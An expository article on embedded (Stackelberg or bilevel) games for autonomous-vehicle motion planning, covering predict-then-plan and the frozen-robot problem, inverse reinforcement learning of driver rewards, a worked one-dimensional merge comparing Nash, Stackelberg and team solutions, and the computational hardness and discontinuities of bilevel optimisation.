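# Embedded games in autonomous driving: planning when each driver's best action depends on the other's response

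## Why predicting other drivers is not enough

In autonomous driving, an embedded game is a planning problem that contains another driver's planning problem. The automated car's software, the leader, chooses a plan by assuming that a human driver, the follower, will choose their own best response to it. Most papers write "nested", "bilevel" or "Stackelberg" instead of "embedded", and Burger, Fischer and colleagues use all three words for the same structure in *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*. Researchers took up these games because the more obvious method, forecasting where other cars will go and then planning around them, works badly wherever drivers make room for one another.

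When a car is running out of ramp in dense traffic, the lane beside it may have no gap long enough to enter. A driver in that lane will probably ease off if the ramp car starts to move across, but has no reason to if it stays put. Whether the car should move therefore depends on whether a gap will open, which in turn depends on whether the car moves. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, call this a classic two-player setting in which the ramp is short, the main lane is faster, and the driver on it may or may not yield. As Yoo and Langari (2020) point out in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, a merging driver can also speed up to get in further ahead or slow down to drop in behind. Either move means negotiating with a different main-lane driver.

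### States, costs and horizons

A planner needs the merge in numbers. The state is whatever about the two cars matters for the next few seconds. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, uses four numbers per car: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The control inputs are steering and acceleration. A model of the cars' motion turns the present state and both drivers' inputs into the next state,

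$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\, u_R^t,\, u_H^t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_R$ stands for the inputs of the automated car (R for robot) and $u_H$ for those of the human driver. A trajectory is the path through successive states that a sequence of inputs produces. The planner sets only $u_R$, yet the state it ends up in depends on $u_H$ as well.

The planner compares trajectories by their cost, a single number that is lower for better driving. Burger and colleagues sum the squared deviations from a desired lane position and speed, plus penalties for large inputs and abrupt changes of input. In their weighting, being 1 metre per second off the desired speed adds a hundred times as much to the cost as being 1 metre off the desired lane position. They treat other requirements as hard limits, so the car cannot brake at more than 8 metres per second squared and the outlines of the two cars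 may not overlap. Many authors, including Sadigh, instead maximise a reward, which is a cost with the sign reversed.

The horizon is the period over which the planner adds up the cost. Burger and colleagues use a six-second horizon divided into 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, which covers 60 metres of road at 10 metres per second. In receding-horizon planning, also called model predictive control, the planner works out a plan for the whole horizon, carries out the first step, measures where everyone is now, and plans again. Sadigh's reasons for planning this way are that computing a rule in advance for every situation is intractable for such a complex system, and that the car's sensors have a limited range.

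### Planning around a forecast

The usual way to deal with the unknown $u_H$ is predict-then-plan. The software forecasts what the human driver will do, $\hat u_H$, and then searches for the inputs $u_R$ with the lowest cost given that forecast. The forecast stays fixed during the search, whatever $u_R$ the software tries. If the forecast in the merge has the main-lane driver holding speed, every path into the lane ends in a predicted collision, so the lowest-cost plan is to wait. A fifth of a second later, the planner forecasts again, gets a similar result, and keeps waiting. Replanning lets the car react to a gap that has already opened, but the planner cannot predict that the car's own movement might lead the driver to open one.

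In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in robots moving through crowds of pedestrians. They called it the "freezing robot" problem, though writers on autonomous driving mostly say "frozen robot". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Much of the earlier work on the problem tried to improve the forecasts, because poor forecasts seemed to be the cause. Forecast errors grow with every step ahead until the places where each person might be cover the whole floor.

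Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that sharper forecasts cannot solve it. Write $f^R$ for the robot's path, $f^1,\dots,f^n$ for the paths of $n$ pedestrians, $z$ for the observations so far and $c$ for the cost of a set of paths, including penalties for collisions. A receding-horizon planner minimises the expected cost

$$J(f^R \mid z) = \int c(f^R, f^1,\dots,f^n)\; p(f^1,\dots,f^n \mid z)\; df^1\cdots df^n .$$

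If the forecast is perfect, so that the planner knows every pedestrian's true future path $\bar z^i$, the integral reduces to $c(f^R, \bar z^1,\dots,\bar z^n)$, the cost of moving among $n$ fixed paths. As more people enter a floor of fixed size, there is less free space and the lowest possible cost rises. Uncertainty can only make this worse. The problem is that $p(f^1,\dots,f^n \mid z)$ does not contain $f^R$, so nothing the robot does changes where the people go. For example, if two people are walking side by side, a perfect forecast of this kind keeps them together to the end, so the robot goes around them, although they would have parted to let it through.

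In a sparse crowd or on a quiet motorway, a good forecast is all a planner needs, as Trautman accepts. The argument that prediction is not enough applies to dense conditions, and experiments support it for dense crowds. In 488 robot runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as Trautman's best model, which treats the robot and the people as jointly avoiding one another. Excess caution was also a hazard, and one robot drove into a wall on a detour around people who were passing freely between each other.

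Walking pace in a cafeteria is some way from a motorway ramp. For cars the closest comparison is a simulation by Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. They gave several planners the same prediction network and the same optimiser, varied how cooperative the simulated drivers were, and changed only the way forecast and plan fit together. In a merge into an occupied lane, predict-then-plan got in 37.5 percent of the time. Their own planner, which draws several possible responses for every plan it considers, managed 75 percent. (The paper gives 20 runs per scenario, but these percentages come out as whole numbers of merges only with 16, so the sample is small either way.)

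In their on-ramp test, predict-then-plan took 11.5 seconds per merge against 8.3, and still collided in 10 percent of runs. But three simpler planners that did tie the forecast to the car's own motion collided more often, in 15 to 25 percent of runs, which Mustafa and colleagues attribute to overconfidence that the other driver would yield. Trautman had warned that a model in which everyone gives way to the robot produces an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous robot. Including the other driver's response in the plan cures the hesitation, but the planner must then predict that response correctly. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) still attributes the frozen robot to the separation of prediction from planning, and proposes a controller that keeps wide safety margins while the other driver's character is unclear and relaxes them as it gathers evidence.

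### Estimating another driver's reward

A planner needs some account of what a driver wants if it is to work out that driver's response rather than take a forecast as given. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates this from recorded driving by searching for a reward that would explain the behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour.

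Sadigh assumes that the driver's reward at each step is a weighted sum, $r_H = w \cdot \varphi$, of features chosen by hand. The features measure distance from the edges of the road, distance from the middle of the lane, the gap between actual speed and the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. The weights $w$ are the unknowns. Adding $r_H$ over the horizon gives a total $R_H$, and the model makes better trajectories exponentially more likely:

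$$P(u_H \mid x_0, w) = \frac{\exp R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)}{\int \exp R_H(x_0, u_R, \tilde u_H)\, d\tilde u_H}.$$

The denominator covers every trajectory the driver could have taken. A trajectory with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as probable, so the model allows for drivers who are only fairly good at getting what they want. The algorithm then picks the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. If the recorded driver brakes whenever another car comes close, weights that give closeness little importance make the recordings improbable, so the algorithm moves away from those weights.

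The reliability of such weights depends on the recordings. Sadigh's came from one person in a driving simulator, surrounded by automated cars on precomputed routes, so the recordings don't show drivers responding to one another. Sadigh acknowledges that applying one set of weights to every driver is a strong simplification. A motive missing from the list of features also cannot appear in the result.

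### The regress, and two ways to cut it

$R_H$ contains $u_R$ because the human driver dislikes being close to the automated car. The driver's best plan therefore depends on where that car is going, which the planner has yet to decide. A driver who reasons the same way is also working out how the car will respond. Each plan then depends on the other, with no obvious place to start. Mustafa and colleagues call this a "circular dependency".

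Some planners avoid the endless regress of drivers anticipating each other's responses by assuming that all drivers minimise one shared cost function, as if they were a team. Burger and colleagues doubt that this holds in real traffic, where some drivers care only about their own progress. If each driver has a separate cost function, game theory offers two ways to end this regress.

One way to solve the game is to have one player, the leader, choose a plan first. The follower chooses a best response to that plan, and the leader takes this response into account when choosing. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. The other way is to give neither player priority and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither player could gain by changing only their own.

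In the merge, two pairs of actions satisfy the Nash condition. In the first, the ramp car moves over and the main-lane driver yields, because yielding beats a crash and moving over beats waiting. In the second, the ramp car waits and the main-lane driver keeps going, because waiting beats a crash and keeping going beats yielding. The Nash condition does not choose between these pairs, but adding an order of play selects the first if the ramp car leads and the second if the main-lane driver leads.

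Sadigh prefers a leader-follower game partly because of this ambiguity. The other reasons are that finding the equilibria of the full game takes too much computation, and that people do not solve games in their heads while doing everyday things. The last point seems fair, but the leader-follower version still assumes that the human finds a best response, and drivers have not agreed on who moves first.

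### From markets to merges

The idea of a leader comes from economics. In *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, Heinrich von Stackelberg (1934) studied markets in which one firm decides before its rivals. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, firms set their output at the same time. In Stackelberg's, as INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* explains, the leading firm sets its output first and the others respond to what they observe. In the standard case, if the leader commits to a large output, its rivals' best response is to produce less. A driver behind a car that has committed to a lane is in much the same position as those rivals.

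In von Stackelberg's model, each firm chooses once. According to the short history in Basar and Olsder (1980), papers by Chen and Cruz in 1972 and Simaan and Cruz in 1973 introduced control theory to the version in which players act continuously over time. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, describes it using the same elements as a driving planner: a state, controls, a time horizon and a cost for each player. His example of a leader is a government that fixes economic policy while private firms adjust to it.

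Cruz also states that the leader must know the follower's cost function, and that the follower must know the leader's strategy but not its cost. On the road, inverse reinforcement learning can partly meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet because a human driver isn't told what the car will do over the next six seconds. Sadigh, like Burger and colleagues, assumes that the driver can extrapolate the car's motion well enough over so short a time.

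Traffic researchers used such games to describe drivers before anyone put them in a car's planner. Yoo and Langari credit Kita with an early model of merging as a game between the merging car and a through car that may give way. Yoo (2012) simulated highway driving as a Stackelberg game among three drivers with different dispositions. In Yoo and Langari's later merging model, the ramp driver either merges or stays and the main-lane driver either yields or denies the right of way, with payoffs that depend on how aggressive each driver is. These models were mainly meant to reproduce how people drive and how their driving styles affect traffic flow. From 2016 on, Sadigh and colleagues put the game inside the automated car's controller, where the model computes the human response to each candidate plan.

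## The nested problem defined

Let $u$ stand for what the leader decides and $v$ for what the follower decides. Either can be a single number or a whole six-second trajectory. The leader's cost $J_L(u,v)$ and the follower's cost $J_F(u,v)$ each depend on both decisions, since neither driver wants a collision. For each $u$, the follower's best response is the $v$ with the lowest cost to the follower,

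$$v^*(u) = \arg\min_{v} J_F(u, v),$$

where "arg min" means the minimising $v$ itself and not the cost it achieves. The leader's problem is then

$$\min_{u}\; J_L\big(u,\, v^*(u)\big).$$

The leader's optimal plan and the follower's response to it form the Stackelberg equilibrium. The problem is called nested because the leader must solve the follower's problem for each candidate plan before it can evaluate $J_L$ for that plan. Predict-then-plan instead minimises $J_L(u, \hat v)$, with the same forecast $\hat v$ for every $u$.

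*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) gives a more general version in which the follower must choose from a set $K(u)$ that depends on the leader's decision $u$. This set can rule out collisions by excluding any trajectory through a stretch of road the automated car has taken. Salas counts a leader's decision as feasible only if the follower's problem still has a solution, so the leader may not pick a plan that leaves the other driver no collision-free path.

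Writing $v^*(u)$ as a function assumes that the follower has exactly one best response to each $u$. If several responses were equally good, the leader's cost would depend on which one the follower picked. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (2025) gives this as the reason most of the literature assumes a single best response. The assumption holds throughout the example below, but it can fail in real driving, for instance when braking and changing lanes are equally good for the follower.

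The definition relies on Cruz's two conditions: the leader must know $J_F$, or at least the response $v^*$ that follows from it, and the follower must see $u$ before choosing $v$. The leader must also commit to $u$. Salas mentions a reading that suits human drivers better, in which the leader solves its own optimisation problem with a model of the follower inside it, and there is no game. The car's software then computes the equilibrium, which occurs on the road only if the human behaves as the model predicts.

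### One merge, four solutions

A merge with one number per driver is small enough to solve by hand. Let $u$ be how hard the merging car pushes in, from 0 (it stays on the ramp) to 2 (the entry it would make on an empty road). Let $v$ be how much the driver in the main lane makes way, with 0 for holding speed. The costs are

$$J_L = (u-2)^2 + (u-v)^2, \qquad J_F = v^2 + (u-v)^2.$$

The merging car incurs a penalty for falling short of its preferred entry, and the other driver incurs one for making way. Both also incur the penalty term $(u-v)^2$, a crude measure of danger that grows the further the push exceeds the available room.

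The other driver's best response is the $v$ at which the slope of $J_F$ with respect to $v$ is zero. Solving $2v - 2(u-v) = 0$ gives $v^*(u) = u/2$, so the other driver yields half as much as the merging car pushes.

*Planning around a forecast.* Suppose the planner forecasts that the other driver will hold speed, $\hat v = 0$. It minimises $(u-2)^2 + u^2$, chooses $u = 1$ and predicts a cost of 2. The other driver then makes way by 0.5, so the merging car's cost is 1.25, lower than predicted, and the other driver's is 0.50. Because the planner didn't account for this response, the car merged more cautiously than it needed to.

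For any fixed $v$, the merging car does best with $u = 1 + v/2$. Combining this with $v = u/2$ gives the Nash pair, $u = 4/3$ and $v = 2/3$, at a cost of $8/9$, or about 0.89, to each driver. A planner that kept correcting its forecast would converge to this pair through iterated best response. Having seen the other driver yield 0.5, it would forecast 0.5 and push at 1.25. The driver would then yield 0.625, and the next push would be 1.31. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance. Even once its forecast is exactly right, the planner stays at the Nash pair because it still treats the forecast as fixed.

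In the Stackelberg solution, the leader substitutes the follower's response, $v = u/2$, into its own cost before minimising. The cost becomes $(u-2)^2 + u^2/4$, which is lowest at $u = 1.6$. The follower makes way by 0.8, and the costs are 0.80 for the leader and 1.28 for the follower.

Under joint optimisation, a single planner would control both cars and minimise $J_L + J_F$. It would choose $u = 1.2$ and $v = 0.8$, and each car's cost would be 0.80.

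| Solution | Push $u$ | Way made $v$ | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of $v = 0$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Nash | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Stackelberg | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 2.08 |
| Joint optimisation | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

### Why the leader pushes harder, and who pays

At the Nash pair the merging car has nothing to gain from a slightly harder push as long as $v$ stays at 2/3. But $v$ will not stay there. Each extra unit of push brings half a unit of room, and a unit of room is worth $2(u-v) = 4/3$ to the merging car at that point, so a harder push lowers its cost at a rate of 2/3. Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in a paper on a faster way to compute such equilibria, put the difference in general form. The leader's optimum is where the total derivative along the follower's response vanishes,

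$$\frac{dJ_L}{du} = \frac{\partial J_L}{\partial u} + \frac{\partial J_L}{\partial v}\,\frac{dv^*}{du} = 0,$$

whereas a Nash player sets only the first term to zero. The second term is the influence term. In this merge it favours a harder push because the other driver yields to pressure. If the driver reacted to pressure by closing the gap, $v^*$ would fall as $u$ rose, and the same term would make the leader hold back.

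Here the leader gains only about 10 percent over Nash, while the follower's cost rises by 44 percent. The results are similar for von Stackelberg's two firms. In the version Salas works through, each firm makes a profit of $(p_0-c)^2/9\alpha$ when they choose output simultaneously, where $p_0$ is the price at zero output, $c$ the unit cost and $\alpha$ the rate at which output depresses the price. If one firm leads, its profit rises by an eighth to $(p_0-c)^2/8\alpha$, and the follower's falls by almost half to $(p_0-c)^2/16\alpha$.

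Burger and colleagues produced this behaviour with a full vehicle model. The leader was travelling at 10 metres per second, and its goal was to change lanes. The follower was in the lane it was moving into, 10 metres further back, with a target speed of 15 metres per second. Because the leader minimised only its own cost and predicted that the follower would react, it moved over at once. The follower had to brake and then stay behind the slower car. The leader's problem does not penalise this outcome, since it uses the follower's cost only to predict what the follower will do.

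The follower does not always lose under Stackelberg. Suppose the main-lane driver also disliked a slow merge, which would add $2(u-2)^2$ to $J_F$. This term does not contain $v$, so the best response is still $u/2$, and the Nash and Stackelberg plans do not change. The follower's cost, however, falls from 1.78 at Nash to 1.60 under Stackelberg, because the follower also wants a quick merge. Fieni, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory in Formula 1*, call a Stackelberg solution dominant if both players do better than at Nash, and non-dominant if only the leader does. The example also shows that a planner can predict the follower's response perfectly and still misjudge the follower's cost, since drivers with different costs can respond identically.

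### When the leader can count on its advantage

If the follower has a unique best response to everything the leader might do, the leader never does worse than at Nash. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $(u^N, v^N)$ be a Nash equilibrium. By definition $v^N$ is a best response to $u^N$, and since there is only one, $v^N = v^*(u^N)$. The leader could therefore choose $u^N$ and be sure of getting exactly its Nash cost. It picks the best of all available $u$, and $u^N$ is among them, so

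$$\min_u J_L(u, v^*(u)) \;\le\; J_L(u^N, v^N).$$

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) takes this result from Basar and Olsder's textbook. The result holds even for the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader, but it doesn't cover the follower, who may prefer either arrangement. If the follower's best response isn't unique, the second step of the argument fails, because a follower who sees $u^N$ might pick another best response that is worse for the leader.

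The inequality also applies to the true minimum, which a computer may not find. Fieni and colleagues, who modelled two racing cars over a lap, note that their solver can get stuck at a local optimum where the leader does worse than at Nash. They therefore solve the Nash game first, then have the solver search for a Stackelberg solution where the leader does at least as well.

Leading can bring a sizeable advantage in simulation. In *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020) solved the same highway merge twice, once with the merging car as leader and once as a Nash game. The merging car's lane is about to end. It starts 2 metres ahead of a car in the next lane and is travelling at 20 metres per second, while the other car is travelling at 15. With weights for a "normal" driving style, leading lowered the merging car's costs for safety, comfort and efficiency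 by 22, 20 and 22 percent compared with Nash. As leader, the car decided to change lanes later, after 5.36 seconds instead of 5.04, at a slightly higher speed and with a gap of 18.9 metres instead of 18.1. Pushing harder here therefore meant building a bigger lead first. The same game determined the neighbouring car's acceleration, so the result illustrates the inequality but is not evidence about human drivers.

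The effect on the follower also varies. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, simulated intersections without traffic lights where every car was automated. Followers drove at nearly the same speeds under both solutions, while the leader changed its speed. In one test with five cars, the smallest margin between two cars' arrival times at the point where their paths crossed rose from 2.53 to 3.93 seconds.

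The leader's advantage depends on commitment. In the quadratic merge, once the other driver has yielded by 0.8, the leader would minimize its cost by reducing its push from 1.6 to 1.4, which would bring the cost down to 0.72. A follower who anticipated this would yield only 0.7, the leader would then prefer 1.35, and the two would converge to the Nash pair. A car already halfway across the lane marking is partly committed. But a planner that recomputes its plan every fifth of a second can always ease off, so its commitment is mostly a modeling assumption.

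The follower must also see the push. If the main-lane driver is looking elsewhere and expects the Nash push of 4/3, the driver yields 2/3 whatever the merging car does. The merging car's cost would then be 1.03 if it pushed at 1.6, compared with 0.89 if it pushed at 4/3.

### When the leader misjudges the response

The leader minimises the cost predicted by its model of the follower. If the model is wrong, the leader's actual cost can be higher than at Nash. The proof above does not rule this out, because $v^N = v^*(u^N)$ holds for the follower's real response and not for the predicted one.

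Suppose the main-lane driver minds making way three times as much as the planner assumes, so that the real cost is $3v^2 + (u-v)^2$ and the real response is $u/4$. The planner still assumes a response of $u/2$ and pushes at 1.6. It gets 0.4 of room instead of 0.8, and its cost is 1.60. With this driver, the planner's cost would have been lower at the Nash equilibrium (1.47) or with the simple forecast of $v=0$ (1.56). If the driver doesn't react at all, the planner that expects a response has a cost of 2.72, compared with 2.00 for the planner that uses the simple forecast.

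The leader can misjudge the driver's response somewhat and still benefit from leading. If it pushes by 1.6 on the assumption that the driver will respond by 0.5 of that, it still beats the Nash cost for that driver as long as the real fraction lies between about 0.35 and 0.75. Below 0.35 it has pushed too hard, and above 0.75 not hard enough. On a road, overestimating how far someone will yield is the more serious error because it leaves the car in a space that hasn't opened, while underestimating it loses the car a little time.

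In a game where each player makes a single decision, no wrong model of the follower can give the leader a lower cost than the correct one, because the correct model makes the leader minimise its actual cost. Over several steps, a wrong model can do better. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) gives an eight-step example in which both players steer one shared quantity. The leader greatly overestimates how much the follower cares about that quantity and underestimates how much it cares about effort. The leader therefore steers very little and ends up with a lower cost than it would have had with the correct model, presumably because the false belief commits it to leaving the work to the follower. This is not a sound way to plan a merge, but it shows that when decisions repeat, a better model of the follower does not always lower the leader's cost.

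Another way to deal with misjudgement is to assume less about the follower. According to *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), the standard Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower always picks a best response. Under a softer model, quantal response, the follower is only more likely to pick better options, much as in the reward model used in inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's robust equilibrium needs less prior knowledge of the follower than quantal response does, but the paper raises the concern that the leader could become more cautious and give up some of its advantage.

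### Team problems, zero-sum games and conditioned forecasts

In the merge, the team plan, which minimises one shared cost, has the lowest total cost. The merging car's cost is 0.80, the same as when it leads. The main-lane driver also yields the same 0.8 as in that case, but at a cost 0.48 lower because the merging car pushes more gently. However, the plan is unstable if each driver minimises only their own cost. Faced with a push of 1.2, the main-lane driver would rather yield 0.6 than 0.8. If the merging car has planned for 0.8, its cost then rises to 1.00, which is higher than at the Nash equilibrium. The plan therefore requires a way to hold both drivers to it, and Lin and Tian accordingly associate cooperative driving games with vehicles that communicate or coordinate their actions.

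A considerate leader is something else again. Burger and colleagues let the leader minimise

$$\alpha J_F + (1-\alpha) J_L,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the follower's cost counts, while the follower goes on minimising $J_F$ alone. With equal weights in the quadratic merge, the leader pushes at 1.14 and the costs are 1.06 and 0.65. Their sum, 1.71, beats Nash but falls short of the team's 1.60, because the follower is still looking after itself. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the push shrinks to 0.04 and the car practically stays on the ramp. In their lane-change simulation, too, the leader at this setting interfered with the follower as little as possible, and they compare its excessive caution to that of planners that only react to predictions.

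In a zero-sum game the follower's cost is the leader's cost with the sign reversed, so one driver's gain is the other's loss. Traffic is rarely zero-sum, since both drivers lose in a crash. In the merge, going from the Stackelberg plan to the team plan saves the follower 0.48 and costs the leader nothing, which would be impossible in a zero-sum game. A planner that treated the main-lane driver as an opponent would assume the most harmful response available. If $v$ can lie anywhere from 0 to $u$, that response is always $v = 0$, and the planner chooses the same timid push of 1 as it would if it forecast that the driver will hold speed. Leading can also give no advantage in a zero-sum game. Fiez and colleagues note that the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria are the same in zero-sum games where the leader's cost curves upwards in the leader's decision and downwards in the follower's.

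A forecast conditioned on the leader's plan is easier to confuse with a best response. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) says such a forecast should answer the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", and $v^*(u)$ answers the same question. But a best response follows from the driver's cost, so the planner can change $u$ and recompute $v$, while a learned forecast is based on which $v$ went with which $u$ in recorded traffic. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that conditioning on an action does not by itself show how the world would respond to an intervention that nobody chose.

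The two can differ if, for example, half of all main-lane drivers are generous and yield 0.8 of any push, while the other half are stubborn and yield 0.2. Human drivers on the ramp can often tell which is which from a wave or a touch of the brakes, and they push at 1.6 in front of generous drivers but only at 1.0 in front of stubborn ones. In the recordings, a push of 1.6 is always met with 1.28 of room. A network given only $u$ and $v$ will predict 1.28 for a push of 1.6, which correctly describes the recordings. An automated car that relies on this prediction and pushes at 1.6 in front of everybody will get 0.8 on average, and 0.32 from a stubborn driver.

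A cost function fitted to the same recordings can also be wrong if whoever fits it assumes that all drivers share one set of weights. But its assumptions are explicit. It specifies what the driver wants and how the driver would act on it for any $u$, including pushes that no human tried. If a learned forecast does capture the effects of a changed plan, the planner can use it in place of $v^*(u)$, and the leader's problem stays the same.

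## Why exact solutions are out of reach on the road

The merge with one number per driver was easy because the other driver's best response was a formula, $v^*(u) = u/2$. Nobody has such a formula for six seconds of steering and acceleration, and without one, a planner that looks for the leader's exact optimum faces five difficulties. The first two follow from theorems. Nested problems can take impractically long to solve in the worst case, and the leader's cost can jump, sometimes so that no best plan exists. The third is also mathematical, since the follower's own problem is non-convex, but how much this matters depends on the solver. The last two are practical. There are many states and cars to account for, and the planner has only a fraction of a second to plan around a driver whose preferences it can't observe.

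### What the hardness theorems prove

The simplest nested problems are linear bilevel problems, in which both players' costs and limits are linear in $u$ and $v$. Without the nesting, such a problem would be an ordinary linear program. Computers solve those efficiently because the allowed points form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two allowed points is also allowed. Requiring $v$ to be a best response to $u$ makes the set nonconvex.

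Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques in Bilevel Optimization*, show this with an example in which each player chooses one number. In a slightly adapted version, the leader picks $u$ between 0 and 1 and wants $v$ to be small, while the follower makes $v$ as large as the limits $v \le 1+2u$ and $v \le 3-2u$ allow. The follower's best response rises from 1 to 2 as $u$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 1 as $u$ reaches 1. The leader's best plans are therefore $u = 0$ and $u = 1$, with worse ones in between. If the leader also refuses any plan that makes $v$ exceed 1.5, its allowed plans split into two separate pieces, $u \le 0.25$ and $u \ge 0.75$. An automated car that refused to make another driver brake harder than a set rate would have a limit of this kind.

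With many variables, the number of pieces can be very large. Sugishita and Carvalho (2025), in *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, credit Jeroslow with the first proof, in 1985, that linear bilevel problems are NP-hard. The proof concerns deciding whether the leader has a plan whose cost is at most a given threshold. If a method could always decide this in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, there would be a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. No such method is known. In 1992 Hansen, Jaumard and Savard showed that the problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even if all the numbers are small. It also stays hard when the follower's cost is the negative of the leader's.

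In an ordinary linear program, a solver that finds no improvement nearby has found the optimum. Vicente, Savard and Júdice proved in *Descent Approaches for Quadratic Bilevel Programming* (1994) that even checking for nearby improvements is NP-hard in a linear bilevel problem. In their construction, the leader sets a number $x_0$ and further numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, each between $1/2 - x_0$ and $1/2 + x_0$. The follower maximizes each $z_i$, which can be at most the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer end of its range, and the leader minimizes the sum of the $z_i$. That sum is zero only if every $x_i$ is at one end of its range, so each $x_i$ represents a yes-or-no choice. Further constraints on the $x_i$ encode a logic puzzle about those choices. To decide whether the point with $x_0 = 0$ is strictly better than every point near it, a solver must decide whether the puzzle has a solution.

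Sugishita and Carvalho proved that the threshold question remains NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP) even when the leader chooses only a single number between 0 and 1. In their proof, the follower's linear program extracts the base-3 digits of that number and treats them as yes-or-no values. The leader's best cost is −1 if some choice of values satisfies a given logical formula, and 0 otherwise. A local optimum is easier to find in this case, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for doing so.

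Smooth problems can be harder. In *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) proved that the threshold question is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard, one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, when costs are polynomials of degree at most five and each of the follower's variables is confined to an interval. Their proof uses a puzzle in which the leader must propose a whole number, within a given range, that no selection from a list of integers adds up to. The follower looks for a selection that does. Checking a proposed number means ruling out every selection, so even a correct answer is hard to confirm. A planner faces a similar difficulty when it has to confirm that the other driver has no better response than the predicted one.

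These theorems cover families of problems with no limit on size, rather than merging specifically. They show that some problems in each family are hard, but an algorithm can still be fast on the ones that occur in traffic. In *New Branch and Bound Rules for Linear Bilevel Programming* (1989), Hansen, Jaumard and Savard solved linear problems with up to 250 leader variables, 150 follower variables and 150 constraints.

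The size of the follower's problem also matters. *A Note on the Complexity of Bilevel Linear Programs in Fixed Dimensions* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2025) shows that a linear bilevel problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of follower constraints is fixed. The same holds for a fixed number of follower variables, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. With $n$ variables and $m$ constraints, the follower's optimal value has at most $\binom{n+m}{m}$ linear pieces. The leader can solve one linear program for each piece and keep the best result. For a follower with two variables and ten constraints, that is at most 66 linear programs. For a follower with 30 steps of steering and acceleration, and an upper limit on each input, the same bound is about $10^{35}$. The theorems therefore don't rule out fast exact solutions for small merges, but they don't guarantee them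 for detailed ones.

### Jumps and ties

A driver who either yields or doesn't can make the leader's cost jump. Suppose that yielding costs the follower 1 and that holding its place costs $u^2$, where $u$ is again how hard the merging car pushes. The leader pays $u^2/2$ for pushing, plus 3 if the follower does not yield. The follower yields once $u$ exceeds 1, so the leader's cost is

$$J_L(u, v^*(u)) = \begin{cases} u^2/2 + 3 & \text{if } u < 1,\\ u^2/2 & \text{if } u > 1. \end{cases}$$

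At $u = 1$ the follower is indifferent, so the definition of a best response doesn't determine which response it chooses. Under the optimistic rule, the follower picks whichever of its equally good responses is best for the leader, and the leader has an optimum at $u = 1$ with a cost of 0.5. Under the pessimistic rule, the follower picks the one that is worst for the leader, and the leader's cost at $u = 1$ is 3.5. Its cost is only 0.605 at $u = 1.1$ and about 0.510 at $u = 1.01$. The leader can always lower its cost by moving closer to 1 from above, but the cost jumps at 1 itself, so no optimum exists.

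Bolte and colleagues show more generally that if both costs are continuous and the follower's options form a closed and bounded set, the leader's cost under the optimistic rule always takes the lower value at a jump. A minimum then exists if the leader's options are also closed and bounded. Under the pessimistic rule, the cost takes the higher value, and there may be no minimum. Jumps can occur even when both players' costs are smooth. If the follower's variable is unbounded, almost any cost curve that takes the lower value at its jumps can arise from a nested problem with smooth costs.

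The follower's best response still jumps if the follower can yield by any fraction $v$ between 0 and 1, at a cost of $v + (1-v)u^2$. This cost is a straight line in $v$, so the best response is to yield fully or not at all. The quadratic merge had no jump because the follower's cost there was strongly convex, meaning it curved upwards in $v$ by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This gives a single best response that changes smoothly with $u$. Many algorithms for nested problems have guarantees only when the follower's cost is strongly convex.

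A planner can get around the missing optimum by pushing a little harder than necessary. The jump is a bigger problem for a local solver, which improves a plan through small steps that lower the cost. A solver that starts at $u = 0.5$, where the cost is 3.125, reduces $u$ to 0, where the cost is 3. The influence term doesn't help, because the driver's response is constant on each side of the jump. The slope at $u = 0.5$ therefore doesn't indicate that a push just above 1 would lower the cost to about 0.5.

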